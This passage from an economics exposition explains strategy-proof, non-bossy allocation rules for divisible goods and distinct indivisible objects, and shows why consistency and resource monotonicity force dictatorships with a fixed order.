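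With several goods, resource monotonicity can also be used to show that each good is divided separately. If the supply of oil falls to zero, nobody's share of flour can rise, and since the total amount of flour is unchanged, nobody's share changes. So we can study the division of the flour as if there were no oil. Suppose Ana now changes her report but keeps the same ideal amount of flour. By same-sidedness, her old and new shares are on the same side of that amount, and there is no oil to make up for a worse share. Strategy-proofness then implies that her share stays the same, and non-bossiness implies that the others' shares do too. The division of the flour therefore depends only on the ideal amounts of flour. This proof is much shorter than the one from replacement monotonicity, which has to work with one fixed supply.

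### A smaller family than the sequential rules

When the group and the supply are fixed, every separably concave rule is a multidimensional sequential rule, but the converse is false. Some sequential rules cannot be part of any consistent and resource monotonic rule, even with a single good.

Suppose 12 hours of work are available and the reference division for scarcity is (4, 4, 4). Any hours that Ana releases go first to Ben, Ben's go first to Cleo, and Cleo's go first to Ana. The third person gets only the hours that the first recipient doesn't want. This is a sequential rule, so it is strategy-proof, efficient and replacement monotonic.

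If Ana wants no work and Ben and Cleo want 12 hours each, Ben gets 8 hours and Cleo gets 4. A consistent rule would also have to divide 12 hours this way between Ben and Cleo alone. By the same reasoning, it would have to give Cleo 8 hours and Ana 4 when only those two share the work, and Ana 8 and Ben 4 when only Ana and Ben share it.

Now suppose all three want 12 hours, and the supply grows from 12 to 36. Everyone starts with 4. Under a resource monotonic rule, Ben and Cleo's combined hours rise without jumps from 8 to 24. When their total is 12, consistency requires that Ben have 8 and Cleo still have 4, so Ben goes above 4 before Cleo does. Similarly, Cleo goes above 4 before Ana, and Ana before Ben, which is impossible.

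Erlanson and Szwagrzak state in their introduction that when there are several goods, the only efficient rule in their class is a "sequential dictatorship", by which they mean one with a fixed order. They give no proof there, but it follows from Amorós's theorem if anyone could take the whole supply. One person in each pair must be a dictator over the other. The role cannot pass to the other person when the supply grows, because if both wanted everything, the former dictator would go from everything to nothing. The pairs cannot form a ring either. If Ana dictated to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ana, and all three wanted everything, consistency would leave each of them with nothing. So the pairs follow a fixed order, and by the argument about pairs above, the same order applies to every group.

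### Distinct objects

Many goods are indivisible and different from one another. Suppose the cooperative is giving away an oven, a freezer and a bicycle. Each object goes to one person, a person may receive several, and no money changes hands.

Under a dictatorship, if Ana chooses first and wants the oven and the freezer, she takes both, and Ben can have the bicycle. With three or more people, the order may depend on what people take. Kratz (2014), in *Overlapping Multiple Assignments*, defines a sequential dictatorship as a rule with a fixed first chooser, under which the bundles already taken determine who chooses next. It is a serial dictatorship if the order is always the same.

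Ana and Ben can avoid dictatorship by dividing priority over the objects between them. Ana decides whether to take the oven and the freezer, Ben decides whether to take the bicycle, and whatever one declines goes to the other. Suppose both want all three objects and value a bundle at the sum of its objects' values, which are as follows.

| | Oven | Freezer | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 9 |
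| Ben | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Ana gets the oven and the freezer, worth 7 to her, and Ben gets the bicycle, worth 3 to him. If they swapped the oven for the bicycle, Ana's bundle would be worth 12 to her and Ben's 8 to him, so the rule is inefficient.

The rule is strategy-proof as long as each object Ana wants is worth having whatever else she gets, and the same is true for Ben. But suppose Ana wants the freezer only to sell ice cream from the bicycle, and would rather have nothing than the freezer alone. If she honestly asks for both and Ben keeps the bicycle, she gets only the freezer, so she would have done better to say she wanted nothing.

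Caspari (2020), in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment*, develops a similar idea for practical uses such as assigning teaching positions to graduate students. The planner sorts the objects into separate sets, and people take turns choosing from them. They only have to pick their favourite object when their turn comes, and the procedure is strategy-proof.

### Which conditions lead to which dictatorship

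Only dictatorships remain under several sets of conditions if preferences can be more complicated or the rule must be efficient. *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (Pápai, 2001) requires citizen sovereignty, which means that every possible division results from some profile of reports, rather than requiring efficiency directly. The earlier working paper, *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, requires efficiency and allows an object's value to depend on what else a person receives.

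*Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (Ehlers and Klaus, 2003) obtains similar results for a narrower class of preferences. According to Kratz, these preferences are separable, so whether a person wants an object doesn't depend on what else they have. A rule is coalitional strategy-proof if no group can lie in a way that helps one of its members and hurts none. *Strategy-proofness, solidarity, and consistency for multiple assignment problems* (Klaus and Miyagawa, 2002) instead combines strategy-proofness and efficiency with conditions on how a rule treats different groups. One of these, population monotonicity, requires that when some people leave, those who remain either all do at least as well as before or all do no better.

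John William Hatfield's 2009 theorem covers problems in which a quota determines how many objects each person receives.

| Result | Conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pápai | strategy-proof, non-bossy, citizen sovereignty | sequential dictatorships |
| Pápai | the same, with a stronger form of non-bossiness | serial dictatorships |
| Ehlers and Klaus | efficient, coalitionally strategy-proof | sequential dictatorships |
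| Ehlers and Klaus | the same, plus resource monotonic | serial dictatorships |
| Klaus and Miyagawa | strategy-proof, efficient, and either consistent or population monotonic | serial dictatorships |
| Hatfield | strategy-proof, efficient, non-bossy | sequential dictatorships with quotas |

Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas*, had already added neutrality, the condition that the objects' names don't matter, and found rules in which people choose in turn up to a quota. Monte and Tumennasan (2015), in *Centralized Allocation in Multiple Markets*, study objects from several markets, such as different types of object or different periods. A rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and non-bossy across all the markets must again be a sequential dictatorship.

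A condition weaker than efficiency is sometimes enough to single out serial dictatorships. *Who Picks First?* (2026) considers rules that use only people's rankings of single objects. Such a rule is non-wasteful, neutral, strategy-proof and non-bossy exactly when it is a serial dictatorship with quotas. Non-wastefulness, the weaker condition, roughly means that no object goes unused while somebody wants it and has room for it. Neutrality excludes rules like Ana and Ben's, which treat the bicycle differently from the oven.

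These dictatorships are also unfair, even with quotas. If at least two people receive more than one object, someone may prefer another person's bundle no matter which single object is removed from it. *Who Picks First?* cites a related theorem by Coreno and Balbuzanov showing that no non-wasteful rule that respects a priority order can both avoid this kind of envy and satisfy even a weak form of strategy-proofness.

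### Why the order becomes fixed

Suppose Ana chooses first. If she takes the oven, Ben chooses second, and otherwise Cleo does. Ana wants only the oven, while Ben and Cleo both want the freezer and the bicycle.

| Objects available | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezer, bicycle | nothing | nothing | freezer, bicycle |
| oven, freezer, bicycle | oven | freezer, bicycle | nothing |

For distinct objects, resource monotonicity requires that nobody be worse off when there are more objects. This rule violates the condition, because Cleo loses everything when the oven arrives. It also violates consistency, because Ben and Cleo have the same two objects between them and the same preferences in both cases, but the objects go to different people. A fixed order between Ben and Cleo avoids both problems.

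Even a fixed order may not be enough if objects complement each other. Suppose Ana likes all three objects best, then the oven with the freezer, then getting nothing. Ben likes the freezer with the bicycle best, then getting nothing. Only two divisions are efficient: Ana gets everything, or Ben gets the freezer and the bicycle while the oven goes unused. If Ana gets everything and the oven then disappears, Ben gains, because efficiency requires that he get the other two objects. If Ben gets the freezer and the bicycle, and the bicycle then disappears, Ana gains, because she gets the oven and the freezer. Kratz uses this example to prove that no efficient rule is resource monotonic when every strict ranking of bundles is possible.

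### Why unanimity leaves more room for flour and oil

Many strategy-proof, unanimous and non-bossy rules for dividing flour and oil are inefficient. For indivisible objects, if agents can have any strict ranking of bundles, every rule with these three properties is efficient.

Suppose a rule gives Ana the oven and the freezer and Ben the bicycle, although both would gain by swapping the oven for the bicycle. Now suppose both rankings change so that each person puts the bundle they would have after the swap first and their present bundle second. The only bundle now ranked above each person's present one was already above it. Since the rankings have no ties, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness imply Maskin monotonicity, so the division stays the same. But Ana and Ben can now both receive their favourite bundles, so unanimity requires the swap. The rule therefore could not have chosen the original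 division.

Citizen sovereignty is enough to start this argument. If the rule chooses the division after the swap for some profile, it still chooses that division after everyone moves their bundle in it to the top of their ranking.

The argument fails if Ana judges each object separately. If her favourite bundle is the freezer and the bicycle, she doesn't want the oven, so she prefers the freezer alone to the freezer with the oven. The freezer and the oven therefore cannot be her second choice. The same thing happens with divisible goods, since every bundle on the way from Ana's present bundle to her new peak must be better than the present one. This is why rules that share out priorities can be unanimous without being efficient. Ana and Ben's rule for the three objects is separably concave if we treat each object as a good with a supply of one unit.

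Adding monotonicity therefore has very different effects in the two settings. A planner who requires efficiency, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness can decide only the order in which people choose, and adding consistency or resource monotonicity prevents that order from depending on what they choose. Under unanimity, with preferences like those for flour and oil, the same two conditions require only that the rules for different groups and supplies be compatible with one another. The planner can still choose two functions for every person and every good.
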